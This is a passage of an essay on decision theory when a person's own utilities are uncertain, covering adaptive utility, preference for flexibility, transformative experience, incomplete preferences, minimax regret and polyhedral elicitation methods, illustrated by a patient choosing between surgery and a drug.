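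Houlding (2008) worked out the foundations in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. He calls the unknown quantity the chooser's state of mind, θ, and each value of θ stands for one complete set of preferences. The patient can't choose her θ, and it stays the same while she learns about it. If she finds after a month on the drug that she hardly minds a partial recovery, on this theory she never would have minded much but didn't know it. Houlding's running example is a shopper who has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can smell the banana and ask her friends about it, but can't taste it before buying it. He adds that test drives would be pointless if buyers already knew how much they liked a car.

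Cyert and DeGroot also hoped that adaptive utility would explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that no utility function can fit. Houlding doubts this explanation because it works only if people learn about their preferences merely from being offered the lotteries. He also thinks fashions come mostly from changes in taste, which adaptive utility doesn't cover, rather than from people discovering tastes they already had.

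### A single choice

To evaluate a treatment, the patient averages over her possible states of mind as well as over the outcomes:

EU(action) = sum over θ of P(θ) × [sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × u(outcome | θ)]

If her state of mind has no bearing on which outcome she gets, she can do the two sums in the other order:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × [mean utility of the outcome]

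So only the mean utility of each outcome matters. If the patient considers every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely, its mean is 0.5. The drug is then worth 0.5 and surgery 0.7, so she should have the surgery. There is a 30% chance that her true u is above 0.7 and the drug would have been better for her, but she would make the same choice if she knew that u was 0.5. For a single choice, the mean utilities are an ordinary utility function, and Houlding accepts that his theory adds little here.

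The shortcut fails if people's tastes are related to what happens to them. Suppose a different drug gives half of all patients a partial recovery and does nothing for the rest. The patients it helps would value a partial recovery at 0.9, and the others at 0.1. The mean utility of a partial recovery is 0.5, which would make the drug worth 0.25. But only patients who value a partial recovery at 0.9 get one, so the drug is actually worth 0.45.

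### Time to learn

Now suppose the patient can find out her u before she commits herself. She will have the surgery if u turns out to be below 0.7, which has a probability of 0.7, and take the drug otherwise. When u is above 0.7, it is 0.85 on average, so her expected utility is:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.745

Keeping both options open is therefore worth 0.045 to her. The mean of u no longer determines the answer, as three priors with the same mean show:

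| What she believes about u | Choosing now | Learning u first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 0.7 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
| It is either 0 or 1, with equal probability | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Learning what you want usually means giving something up. Suppose the patient can only discover her u by taking the drug for a year, utilities add up over the years, and the surgery will still be available afterwards with the same chance of success. She loses 0.2 in expectation during the trial year, because she gets 0.5 instead of 0.7. Every later year is then worth 0.745 instead of 0.7. The trial is worthwhile if she has at least five years left after it, so a young violinist should probably try the drug first and a very old one shouldn't. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes this kind of experiment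 as an investment. Consumers try different brands early on, and the return is better knowledge of their own preferences.

For longer sequences of choices, Houlding uses backward induction, finding the best decision at each point for every history the chooser might have, including what she might have learned about θ. The number of histories grows very quickly, so the calculations are long even for small problems.

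There is some evidence that shoppers behave like this. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of the laundry detergent that 3,000 American households bought over three years. It compared a model in which shoppers choose whatever seems best now with one in which they also consider what they will learn from trying an unfamiliar brand. The second model fit the purchases slightly better. This small difference is weak evidence of how people approach surgery, but detergent is a fair test of the theory because people buy it often.

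According to Cyert and DeGroot, information that will arrive whatever the chooser does should still affect her first decision. Houlding calls that a mistake, since the information can't favour one first decision over another if she will get it in either case. He is right about choices that don't affect later ones, such as what to have for lunch. But suppose the hospital will send the patient a film next month that shows her exactly what a partial recovery is like. Surgery can't be undone, so if she has it now, the film will come too late to help her choose. She therefore has a reason to start with the drug, even though she learns nothing from the drug itself.

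### What a preference for flexibility reveals

So far the patient has reported her uncertainty as a prior, but an observer could also infer that she is uncertain from how much she dislikes giving up options. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. If the patient knew what she would want, a menu would be as good as its best item, so having both treatments available would be no better than having only the one she would choose. If she strictly prefers the menu with both treatments to either treatment alone, she must be unsure which she will want.

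Kreps's theorem makes this exact for any finite set of options. It puts three conditions on a person's preferences among menus:

- She can rank all the menus consistently.
- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one makes it no better either.

Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a list of possible future tastes, s, and a utility U(item, s) for each item under each taste, such that she ranks menus by:

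V(menu) = sum over s of [highest U(item, s) of any item on the menu]

She behaves as if she will discover her taste and then pick the best item for it, and as if she now cares about the total. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this one constructs the numbers from preferences, so she doesn't need to have thought about her future tastes.

However, several quite different lists of tastes can fit the same preferences. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example with three items, which could be dishes at a dinner some months away. The diner simply prefers longer menus. She might have three possible tastes, each of which values one favourite dish at 2 and the other two at 1. Or she might have three tastes that never leave her indifferent:

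| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Dish B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Dish C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus with one, two and three dishes have values of 4, 5 and 6 on the first list and 3, 5 and 6 on the second. Both lists put the menus in the same order, so we can't tell from her choices which list is right, even though the lists have no taste in common.

Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menus. For example, a diner whose menu has dish A and a coin toss between B and C could be offered a coin toss between A and B as an additional option. With the first list of tastes, the addition is useless and the menu's value stays at 5. With the second, the diner would choose the new coin toss under taste 2, and the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5. Whether the diner values the addition therefore rules out one of the lists. Dekel and colleagues prove that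 the set of possible tastes is essentially unique if each taste obeys expected utility theory.

They also drop Kreps's condition that a larger menu is never worse, because a person who expects to be tempted by an unhealthy snack may prefer a menu without it. They are mainly interested in people who can't list everything that might happen to them. Such a person can still act as if she had a complete list of the ways she might come to feel about her options.

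### Probability and strength of taste

Even a unique list of tastes doesn't reveal how probable the person thinks each taste is. Suppose the patient thinks she is equally likely to be tolerant of a partial recovery (u = 0.9) or averse to it (u = 0.4). Surgery is worth 0.7 to her, the drug 0.65, and a menu with both 0.8. A second patient is 90% sure she will be tolerant, but everything about her recovery would matter nine times as much to her if she turned out to be averse. With a suitable choice of unit, surgery, the drug and the menu with both are again worth 0.7, 0.65 and 0.8. The two patients will make the same choices between menus.

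Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, gives the general reason. A taste enters the value of a menu only through its probability multiplied by its utilities. We can replace the probabilities P(s) with any others, P′(s), as long as they are positive for the same tastes, and rescale the utilities to compensate:

U′(item, s) = U(item, s) × P(s) / P′(s)

Every menu then keeps its value, because the changes cancel out.

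Sadowski's remedy is to let menus depend on a public event related to the person's future taste. In his example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier. Demand tomorrow will be high or low, and only the retailer will observe it. Demand represents her taste because it determines how much she will want each quantity. Consumer confidence will also be high or low, but everyone can observe it, so the contract can offer one menu of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low.

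Suppose high and low confidence are equally probable. The retailer says that an extra 10% chance of a large delivery when confidence is high is worth as much to her as an extra 20% chance when confidence is low. The menus also let her choose a small delivery, so either improvement helps her only if demand is high. She values a large delivery under high demand equally in both cases, so that value cancels out. High demand must therefore be twice as probable when confidence is high as when it is low. If a similar comparison shows that low demand is half as probable when confidence is high, the only probabilities of high demand that fit both answers are 2/3 with high confidence and 1/3 with low confidence.

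Sadowski proves that, given the probabilities of the public events, this works exactly when those events are relevant enough. Whenever two menus differ in value to the person under at least one of her possible tastes, some event must make her strictly prefer one of them. In practice, there must be at least as many public events as possible tastes, and the events must affect the probabilities of those tastes in different ways.

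The method also requires assuming that confidence affects the probability of high demand but not the value of a delivery when demand is high. Sadowski shows that this assumption does not restrict which contracts the retailer prefers, so her choices could never show that it is false. A doctor using the method would need something like a sister with the same illness, whose experience changes how likely the patient is to be tolerant but not how much recovery would matter to her in either case. It is hard to be confident that any real event meets this condition.

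### The scale problem

The same freedom to rescale causes trouble for anyone who wants to calculate with a prior over utility functions. Take the first patient again, who is equally likely to have a u of 0.9 or 0.4. The mean is 0.65, so she should choose surgery. Now multiply every utility in the first function by ten, so that full recovery is worth 10 and partial recovery 9. This changes none of that function's own preferences, since the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. But the averages become:

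surgery: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.85

drug: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.7

She should now take the drug. Any factor above 1.5 reverses the choice. Multiplying the first function by ten has the same effect as raising its probability from 1/2 to 10/11.

To decide, the patient needs both a prior over her possible preferences and a way to weigh a difference in one possible utility function against a difference in another. This is the problem of comparing utilities between people, applied to two versions of the same patient.

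Given this, Boutilier (2003) examined when it makes sense to average over utility functions. As Houlding describes his condition, all the possible functions must agree on which outcome is best, which is worst, and what value each of these two has. If full recovery is always 1 and no recovery always 0, we again get 0.65 and choose surgery.

Houlding objects that this is unreasonable for many decisions. The shopper might turn out to prefer apples to bananas or the reverse, so her possible utility functions may not share a best outcome. Even if they do, she might care much more about the difference between the best and worst outcomes under one utility function than under another.

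The condition also makes the decision depend on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add death, which neither treatment can cause, at −1 in the first function and −4 in the second. Both functions still agree on the best and worst outcomes, so we can rescale them to run from death at 0 to full recovery at 1. Partial recovery is then worth 0.95 in the first function and 0.88 in the second, and no recovery is worth 0.5 and 0.8. Surgery now has a mean of 0.895 and the drug 0.915, so adding an outcome that can't occur has changed the recommendation. The original scale treats the gap between full recovery and no recovery as equal in both states of mind, while the new one treats the gap between full recovery and death as equal. The patient's preferences within each state of mind don't tell us which is right.

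Houlding's own proposal is to extend the standard gamble to pairs of an outcome and a state of mind. The chooser picks the best pair and the worst pair, gives them values of 1 and 0, and places the ends of every other utility function between them by naming gambles she finds equally good. In his medical example, a patient may care only about the speed of recovery, or equally about speed and side effects. Both the best and the worst pair belong to the first state of mind. She considers the best result in the second state of mind as good as a 0.7 chance of the best pair, and the worst result as good as a 0.2 chance of it. The second function must therefore run from 0.2 to 0.7, so we multiply it by 0.5 and add 0.2. (Houlding's text has 0.4 and 0.3, which don't satisfy his equations.)

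This method lets the importance of an outcome vary between states of mind. But it requires a patient to compare, for example, a partial recovery as someone who would hardly mind it with a gamble on full recovery as someone who would mind a partial one terribly. Nobody can offer her that gamble, since she can't choose her state of mind. Houlding admits that if she could evaluate all such pairs, she would know her preferences, and much of the reason for adaptive utility would disappear.

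He also suggests describing states of mind by comparison with familiar things. One state of mind might be that "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food", and another that they are as bad as her least favourite. This seems more promising, because the shopper already knows how much she likes both foods, and they needn't be the best and worst outcomes. The comparison fixes the scale if she values those two foods the same in every state of mind. That is plausible when she is unsure about bananas, but less so when she is unsure about an illness that might change how much she cares about everything else.

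### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of the most important decisions, a person can't fill in the utilities. Her example in *Transformative Choice* (2015) is the decision to have a first child. She argues that if you don't know what it is like to be a parent, you can't rationally decide based on what you think it would be like for you. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, sets out her argument. Part of the value of an outcome is what it is like to live through it, and we assess that part by imagining ourselves in the outcome. But we can't imagine a kind of experience we have never had, so we don't know this part of the value, and it could be good or bad enough to outweigh everything we do know. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes the missing value as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value".

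The argument concerns people who use decision theory to deliberate. Utilities can't be missing in this way if they only summarise preferences that somebody already has, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. But that reply doesn't help someone who hasn't formed a preference yet.

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, answers much as Cyert and DeGroot would. A person who doesn't know her utilities can treat them as part of the unknown state of the world and assign probabilities to them. If she is deciding whether to become a parent, she needs to know how good parenthood might turn out to be, but not what it is like. She can learn how good it might be from other people. If a survey of people like her finds that 70% of parents value being a parent highly, she can start with a 70% chance that she will too.

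Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, adds a hypothetical example in which 10% of parents give parenthood a utility of 10, 60% give it 3, and 30% give it −12. If someone is certain that her application to adopt would succeed, her expected utility from applying is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0, she shouldn't apply, even though 70% of parents in the example are better off for having children.

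That result depends on the −12. If it were −9, adopting would come out ahead at 0.1. The numbers come from different people, and we can't tell from their preferences whether one parent's −12 is on the same scale as another's 10. The scale problem therefore affects Pettigrew's reply too. A prospective parent can learn from the survey how often people regret having children, but she needs another way to compare the regret with the joy.

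Paul allows that people can form such probabilities, but thinks that someone who bases a major life choice on them gives up their own point of view. In a passage Pettigrew quotes from her 2014 book, she warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She considers such a choice inauthentic because it rests on what other people value rather than on the chooser's own reflection.

Pettigrew replies that the survey is evidence about the chooser herself. If she learned that the parents surveyed had completely different values from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on it. Someone who was merely following the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems right, since a patient who asks former patients how they cope with a partial recovery is usually trying to find out how she would cope. But Paul could still say that even if the patient can predict how she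 would feel, she doesn't understand why she would feel that way.

The philosopher Sarah Moss defends Paul's conclusion in another way. The figure of 70% may be wrong for adoptive parents, or for parents with little help from their families. As long as the chooser can't rule that out, Moss argues, she doesn't know that her own chance is 70%, and only knowledge can justify a decision of this importance. Pettigrew objects that this would apply equally to a doctor who knows that a treatment worked for 98% of patients in a trial, since her patient may also belong to some group with a different rate. Moss may have found a real problem with relying on statistics, but it isn't specific to unfamiliar experiences.

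Paul's own solution is to choose by revelatory value, her term for the value of discovering what an experience is like, whether or not it is pleasant. A prospective parent would then ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like. Villiger reports that few philosophers have accepted this. If the unknown quality of an experience can outweigh every other value, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. The proposal also doesn't help someone who has to choose between two unfamiliar experiences, as a patient often does.

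It is also unclear how much transformative experiences differ from familiar ones. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli that found people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This could mean that people can imagine new experiences better than Paul thinks, or that they are bad at imagining familiar ones. Either way, the finding makes it harder to claim that deliberation works for ordinary choices and fails only for transformative ones.

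Trivial and serious cases still differ in practice, because serious choices often can't be tried first. Someone who has never eaten Vegemite can taste some before deciding whether to buy a jar, but a parent can't try parenthood for a month and then return to being childless. The patient with an unknown u gained 0.045 because she could learn before committing. If she could learn only by committing, she would lose that gain and have to rely on the mean.

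### Values that change

Some experiences also change what people value. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers spending time with friends to spending time with family, but knows that becoming a parent would reverse this preference. She is unhappy with the prospect of parenthood now but would be happy with it later. Learning more about her utilities doesn't help, because she may already fully know both her current and her future ones.

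Pettigrew suggests evaluating each outcome by a weighted sum of the utilities she has for it at different times in her life. In the treatment example, suppose a violinist puts partial recovery at 0.3 today but knows that she would put it at 0.8 after living with it for some years. If w is the weight she gives to her later view, and 1 − w the weight of her present one, partial recovery is worth 0.3 + 0.5w. The drug is then better only if w is above 0.8. (This assumes that both views use the same scale and agree about full recovery and no recovery.)

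The formula doesn't determine what w should be. Pettigrew considers letting people give more weight to future selves who resemble them now. A left-wing voter could then ignore the possibility that she will be right-wing in thirty years, which seems reasonable. But the same rule would let someone reject parenthood just because parents have different values from hers, even if she sees nothing wrong with those values. Pettigrew thinks something has gone wrong in that case. She can't settle the matter by asking which values she would prefer to have either, since becoming a parent would probably change that preference too.

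## What can be decided when only some preferences are known?

Averaging over possible utility functions requires a probability for each function and a common scale. A doctor who has just met a patient often has neither, but may still know some of the patient's preferences. Nearly every patient ranks full recovery above partial recovery and partial recovery above none. If the patient also says she would rather have a certain partial recovery than a 60% chance of a full one, her utility for partial recovery, u, must be at least 0.6. Several methods keep every utility function that fits facts like these, without assigning probabilities to the functions.

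### Options that lose under every utility function

Suppose a second surgeon offers the same operation with a 0.6 chance of success instead of 0.7. The patient should prefer the first surgeon whatever her u is, because her expected utility is 0.7 with the first and 0.6 with the second.

Stochastic dominance turns this into a general test. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach at least one. The table adds an improved drug that cures 10% of patients and gives the rest a partial recovery.

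| Treatment | Chance of full recovery | Chance of at least partial recovery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, first surgeon | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Surgery, second surgeon | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drug | 0 | 1 | u |
| Improved drug | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + 0.9u |

The test works because we can write expected utility in terms of these two chances:

EU = u × P(at least partial recovery) + (1 − u) × P(full recovery)

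Neither u nor 1 − u is ever negative, so if one option's chances of full recovery and of at least partial recovery are both at least as high as another's, its expected utility can't be lower. The first surgeon therefore dominates the second, and the improved drug dominates the ordinary one. But surgery gives a better chance of full recovery and the drug gives a better chance of at least partial recovery, so we can't choose between them from the order of the outcomes alone.

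When the outcomes are amounts of money, we can often assume something about the shape of the utility function. For a person who is averse to risk, each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, which makes the function concave. A certain 50 dollars is then at least as good as an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars, although the first test couldn't rank them. This stronger test, second-order stochastic dominance, still can't rank a certain 40 dollars against the same gamble, because a mildly risk-averse person would take the gamble and a very risk-averse one would take the 40 dollars.

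### Preferences with gaps

So far only the doctor has lacked information, but the patient herself may be unable to decide whether surgery is better than the drug, worse, or equally good, even after long thought. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition rules this out, and in 1962 the economist Robert Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable of their conditions. He dropped it and showed that there is still a utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the person prefers the first. But the function also ranks lotteries that she can't compare, so we can't recover her preferences from it.

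Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 with a set of utility functions. If a person's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that she finds A at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's under every function in the set.

A patient whose set contains every u from 0.4 to 0.9 prefers the drug to an operation that works 30% of the time, and prefers an operation that works 95% of the time to the drug. She has no preference between the drug and an operation that works 70% of the time, but this doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, she would prefer the operation once its chance of success rose to 71%, but in fact she still has no preference at 71%.

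The theorem describes her preferences but doesn't determine what she should do when they don't rank her options. The most permissive rule lets her take any option unless another is better under every function in her set. Suppose she could also have an older operation that leads to full recovery in 30% of cases, partial recovery in 50% and no recovery in 20%. Its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.5u. The rule permits it because it is better than the drug if u is below 0.6 and better than surgery if u is above 0.8. But it is never the best of the three, because surgery is better than it when u is at most 0.7 and the drug is better than it when u is higher.

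The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one function in the set. This rule excludes the older operation, which seems right because tossing a coin between surgery and the drug would be worth 0.35 + 0.5u, or 0.05 more than the older operation whatever u is. Under both rules, the patient may still choose either surgery or the drug.

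This freedom could lead her into a sure loss. Suppose she has booked an operation with the first surgeon. Someone offers her the drug instead, and she accepts, since she has no preference between them. Then someone offers her an operation with the second surgeon in place of the drug, and she accepts for the same reason. She has now exchanged a 0.7 chance of success for a 0.6 chance, which is worse under every function in her set.

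Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that nothing required her to make both exchanges. She could follow a rule of never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. After giving up the first surgeon, she would refuse the second. The rule works only for people who remember what they have turned down, and it makes choices depend on history. A patient with the same preferences who never had the chance to see the first surgeon could still choose the second over the drug. Some philosophers find this odd, but it harms neither patient.

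She could also avoid the loss by picking one function from her set, such as the one with a u of 0.65, and always choosing by it. She would then behave exactly like someone with complete preferences. But the rule about past options also prevents the loss, so avoiding a sure loss requires only that her choices be consistent with one another, not that she prefer one treatment to the other.

### Choosing by the largest regret

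A doctor who has to recommend one treatment needs a rule that goes further. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, propose minimax regret for software that advises people whose utilities it doesn't fully know. The regret of an option is the expected utility it loses compared with the best option for a given u:

regret(option, u) = EU(best option for u) − EU(option)

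The adviser finds the largest regret each option could have under any utility function still in the set, and recommends the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If the doctor knows only that u is at least 0.6, surgery's regret could be as high as 0.3, because the drug would be worth 1 if u were 1, and surgery is worth 0.7. The drug's regret could be at most 0.1, when u is 0.6. The doctor therefore recommends the drug, since its maximum regret is smaller. If the doctor instead had a belief about u with a mean of 0.65, averaging would favour surgery, because the drug's expected value of 0.65 is below surgery's 0.7.

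Minimax regret depends only on the ends of the range, not on such a belief. With these two treatments, it recommends the drug exactly when the midpoint of the range is above 0.7, and the midpoint here is 0.8. In this simple case, a doctor who considered every value between 0.6 and 1 equally likely would make the same recommendation.

Preference robust optimisation, a method from operations research and finance, uses the same range to score each option by the utility function least favourable to it, then picks the option with the highest score. The least favourable u for the drug is 0.6, so this rule recommends surgery.

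| Rule | What the doctor must supply | Surgery | Drug | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | The order of the outcomes | | | None |
| Highest mean utility | A belief about u with mean 0.65, and a common scale | 0.7 | 0.65 | Surgery |
| Best worst case | The range of u, and a common scale | 0.7 | 0.6 | Surgery |
| Smallest largest regret | The range of u, and a common scale | 0.3 | 0.1 | Drug |

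Stochastic dominance checks each utility function separately, so a unit of utility doesn't have to mean the same in all of them. The other three rules compare numbers from different functions, so they need a common scale. Wang and Boutilier set one by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 in every function. This choice can change the recommendation. Suppose u is either 0.6 or 1, so that the largest regret is 0.3 for surgery and 0.1 for the drug. If everything about her recovery would matter four times as much to the patient when u is 0.6, the drug's largest regret rises to 0.4 and the recommendation changes from the drug to surgery.

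Minimax regret also depends on which other options are available. Suppose an experimental treatment is certain to lead to an outcome so unfamiliar that its utility could be anything from 0 to 1. The treatment's largest regret is 1, so a doctor following this rule wouldn't recommend it. But it might be worth 1 when u is only 0.6, which raises the drug's largest regret to 0.4. Surgery's stays at 0.3, so the doctor should now recommend surgery, even though nothing about surgery or the drug has changed.

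In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) acknowledge this problem and that many people find the rule too cautious, but they defend it for advising other people. Regret in their sense measures an adviser's uncertainty about someone else's utilities, not how the person will feel afterwards. An adviser with many different users will find it hard to construct good probabilities over their utility functions, but upper and lower limits are much easier to obtain. The expected loss also can't exceed the largest regret, whatever the right probabilities are. In the example, if the mean of u is 0.65, the drug gives the patient an expected utility 0.05 lower than surgery would.

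Boutilier and colleagues add that some clients want such a limit. Companies that use software to choose suppliers have complained about advice that is good only on average, because they don't want to "leave money on the table" even if that is unlikely. A hospital that treats thousands of patients might reasonably care more about the average, and could get the probabilities from its records.

The paper's example is a product with three optional features, A, B and C. The user's utility is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on A and B and one that depends on B and C, and the adviser knows only a range for each number. Choosing A and B without C is worth at least 9 + 0 = 9, while choosing A and C without B could be worth as much as 8 + 8 = 16. The first choice could therefore fall short by 7, and no other alternative makes it fall short by more, so 7 is its largest regret. Every other permitted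 combination has a largest regret of at least 10, so the adviser can recommend A and B without C even though it doesn't know any of the user's utilities exactly.

### Questions that reduce regret

If the largest regret is still too high, the adviser can ask standard gamble questions. The most useful question for the decision isn't always the one that halves the range of possible values for u. When u is between 0.6 and 1, asking about a probability of 0.7 brings the largest regret down to 0, because either answer settles the choice. Asking about 0.8 would halve the range, but if u turned out to be below 0.8, surgery and the drug would each still have a largest regret of 0.1.

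Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of picking questions that reduce regret. The first picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces regret most. The second uses the plain average of the reductions from the two possible answers. The third weights each answer by its probability, which the program calculates by treating all remaining utility functions as equally likely.

In Wang and Boutilier's first test, a program bid for three goods in separate auctions. It could make a low, medium or high bid for each good, which gave 27 possible decisions. The user could have a different utility for each of the 8 sets of goods she might win. For each method, Wang and Boutilier simulated 40 users with random utilities and let the program ask up to 40 questions.

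The method that weighted answers by their probability did best. Its largest possible regret fell below 0.1 on average within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The method that used a plain average reached only 0.18 after 40 questions, because it often picked a question whose answer was already known. The method based on the less helpful answer stopped making progress after at most five questions in every run, with a largest possible regret of 0.8 on average. It stops as soon as every question has a possible answer that wouldn't reduce regret, even if the other answer would reduce it a lot.

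The recommendations were much better than these limits suggest. With the best method, the actual loss in utility was below 0.1 after five questions and close to zero within 20. But the program can't measure this loss, so it keeps asking questions after it has found a good decision.

In a second test, the program helped choose flights from Toronto to San Francisco, with outcomes that included delays, missed connections and lost hotel rooms. This time the simulated users had fairly similar utilities. When the program used a rough approximation of the distribution of those utilities to pick its questions, it found the best flight within four questions in every run. The approximation affects only which questions the program asks. If it is wrong, the user may have to answer more questions, but the limit on her regret remains valid.

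Boutilier and colleagues also compared two methods of choosing questions. One halves the largest remaining range of utilities, and the other concentrates on what matters for the current recommendation. The halving method has the better theoretical guarantee, but the second method worked much better in their experiments.

### Cutting the set in half

Market researchers often want to know a person's whole utility function, because they don't yet know which products they will offer her. Halving makes more sense for them. Suppose they score headphones on sound and battery life, and a customer's utility is a weighted sum of the two scores. Let v be the weight of sound and 1 − v the weight of battery life. One pair scores 8 for sound and 4 for battery life, and another scores 5 and 7. The customer should prefer the first pair if:

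8v + 4(1 − v) > 5v + 7(1 − v)

This holds when v is above 0.5, so the researchers learn from her choice which half of the range v is in. With more features, the possible weights form a solid with flat sides, called a polyhedron, and each choice cuts it along a flat surface. Researchers using polyhedral methods design the two products so that the cut passes close to the polyhedron's centre and across its longest direction.

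Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, point out that nobody has proved that the standard polyhedral method always converges to the true weights. Halving the volume isn't enough to guarantee this. If we cut a square in half ten times in the same direction, we are left with a strip with about a thousandth of the area but still as long as the original square. The weights at its two ends may imply very different choices.

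Wei and colleagues avoid such strips by choosing the cuts first and then designing products that produce them. In each round, they find the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron and make one cut per dimension through its centre, all at right angles to one another. They prove that each round shrinks the longest distance across the polyhedron by at least a fixed proportion. Each cut takes one question, so people with complicated preferences still have to answer many. In simulations with weighted sums, the method closed in on the true weights about as fast as the standard one.

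In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) use halving to learn a person's utility for money. They scale the amounts so that the largest is 1, and give it a utility of 1 and receiving no money a utility of 0. They assume that the utility function is increasing and concave, and that its slope never exceeds some limit L. They then find the amount whose utility is most uncertain and ask a standard gamble question that halves that uncertainty.

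If L is 10, for example, a tenth of the largest amount could have any utility from 0.1 to 1. No other amount has such a wide range, so the method asks whether the person prefers this amount for certain to a 0.55 chance of the largest amount and otherwise nothing. If she does, its utility is at least 0.55. Because the function is concave, this also raises the lowest possible utility of larger amounts. For 55% of the largest amount, it rises from 0.55 to 0.775. An older method picks the amount at random and might ask about 70% of the largest amount, where there is much less to learn because the utility can only be from 0.7 to 1.

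Chen and colleagues prove that the set shrinks to the true utility function if the questions continue forever. After m questions, the error at any amount is at most 40L × log₂(m) / m. The error can never exceed 1 anyway, and with an L of 10 this limit falls below 1 only after about 4,900 questions, so the theorem is not useful for a questionnaire of realistic length.

The evidence for short questionnaires comes from simulations. In one, an automated financial adviser invested for a simulated person in five funds and cash, using real weekly returns from 2020 to 2023. It could ask the person one question every four weeks. The table converts the published errors into the typical difference, in percentage points, between the weekly returns of the adviser's portfolio and the best portfolio for the person's true utility function.

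| Questions answered over the whole period | Maximum utility split | Random amounts | Better of two polyhedral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 22 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the first 11 answers. But this was one simulated person, whose utility function had exactly the shape the method assumes. A difference in returns also isn't the same as a loss of utility, since two portfolios with different returns can suit her about equally well.

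After the questions end, many utility functions usually remain possible. Preference robust optimisation would choose a portfolio using the least favourable one, but Chen and colleagues consider this too conservative when the set is large. They instead average the two functions with the largest and smallest areas under their curves, then choose the portfolio with the highest expected utility under that single function.

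### Wrong answers

All of these methods for shrinking the set assume that people answer without error. A wrong answer removes the true utility function from the set, and later answers can't bring it back. If each answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the true function is still in the set is 36% after 20 questions and 10% after 44.

How much this matters depends on the mistake. Suppose the patient's u is 0.52, but she says she prefers a 0.5 chance of full recovery to a certain partial recovery. The adviser concludes that u is below 0.5. Her later answers, if correct, push the estimate up towards 0.5, leaving a harmless error of 0.02. People are most likely to make mistakes like this one, where the two options are almost equally good.

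But if her u is 0.9 and she misreads the same question, the estimate also ends up near 0.5. The adviser then recommends surgery and reports a regret of 0, although she has lost 0.2. The mistake can't be detected from her answers, because all the later questions are about probabilities below 0.5, and someone with a u of 0.499 would answer them the same way.

An adviser can guard against such mistakes by keeping every utility function that contradicts at most a fixed number of answers. Wei and colleagues describe a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that does this. Suppose the patient misreads the question about 0.5 and then correctly says that her u is above 0.25 and above 0.375. If the adviser accepts all three answers, the remaining range is 0.375 to 0.5. If the adviser allows for one wrong answer, the range is 0.25 to 1, which includes her true u of 0.9 but is six times as wide, so she has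 to answer more questions. Other methods assign probabilities to both the utilities and the errors, which this approach avoids.

Neither kind of allowance helps much against the bias that Wakker and Stiggelbout attribute to the standard gamble. A patient who underweights a 0.8 chance of full recovery may prefer a guaranteed partial recovery even if her u is only 0.7. She will give the same answer however often the adviser repeats the question.

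*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) treats both a person's value function and their weighting of probabilities as unknown. It uses cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and how they distort the probabilities of each. The set of preferences the person might have contains combinations of a value function and two weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses, and polyhedral questions narrow down all three. The paper then calculates how much capital an investor needs to hold against a possible loss, assuming the least favourable combination in the set.

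On this approach, the patient's answer shows only that her u is higher than the weight she gives to a 0.8 chance. If that weight could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, her u could be on either side of 0.7, so the doctor would have to learn how she weighs probabilities before using her answer to choose between surgery and the drug.

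## Which question about preferences is worth asking next?

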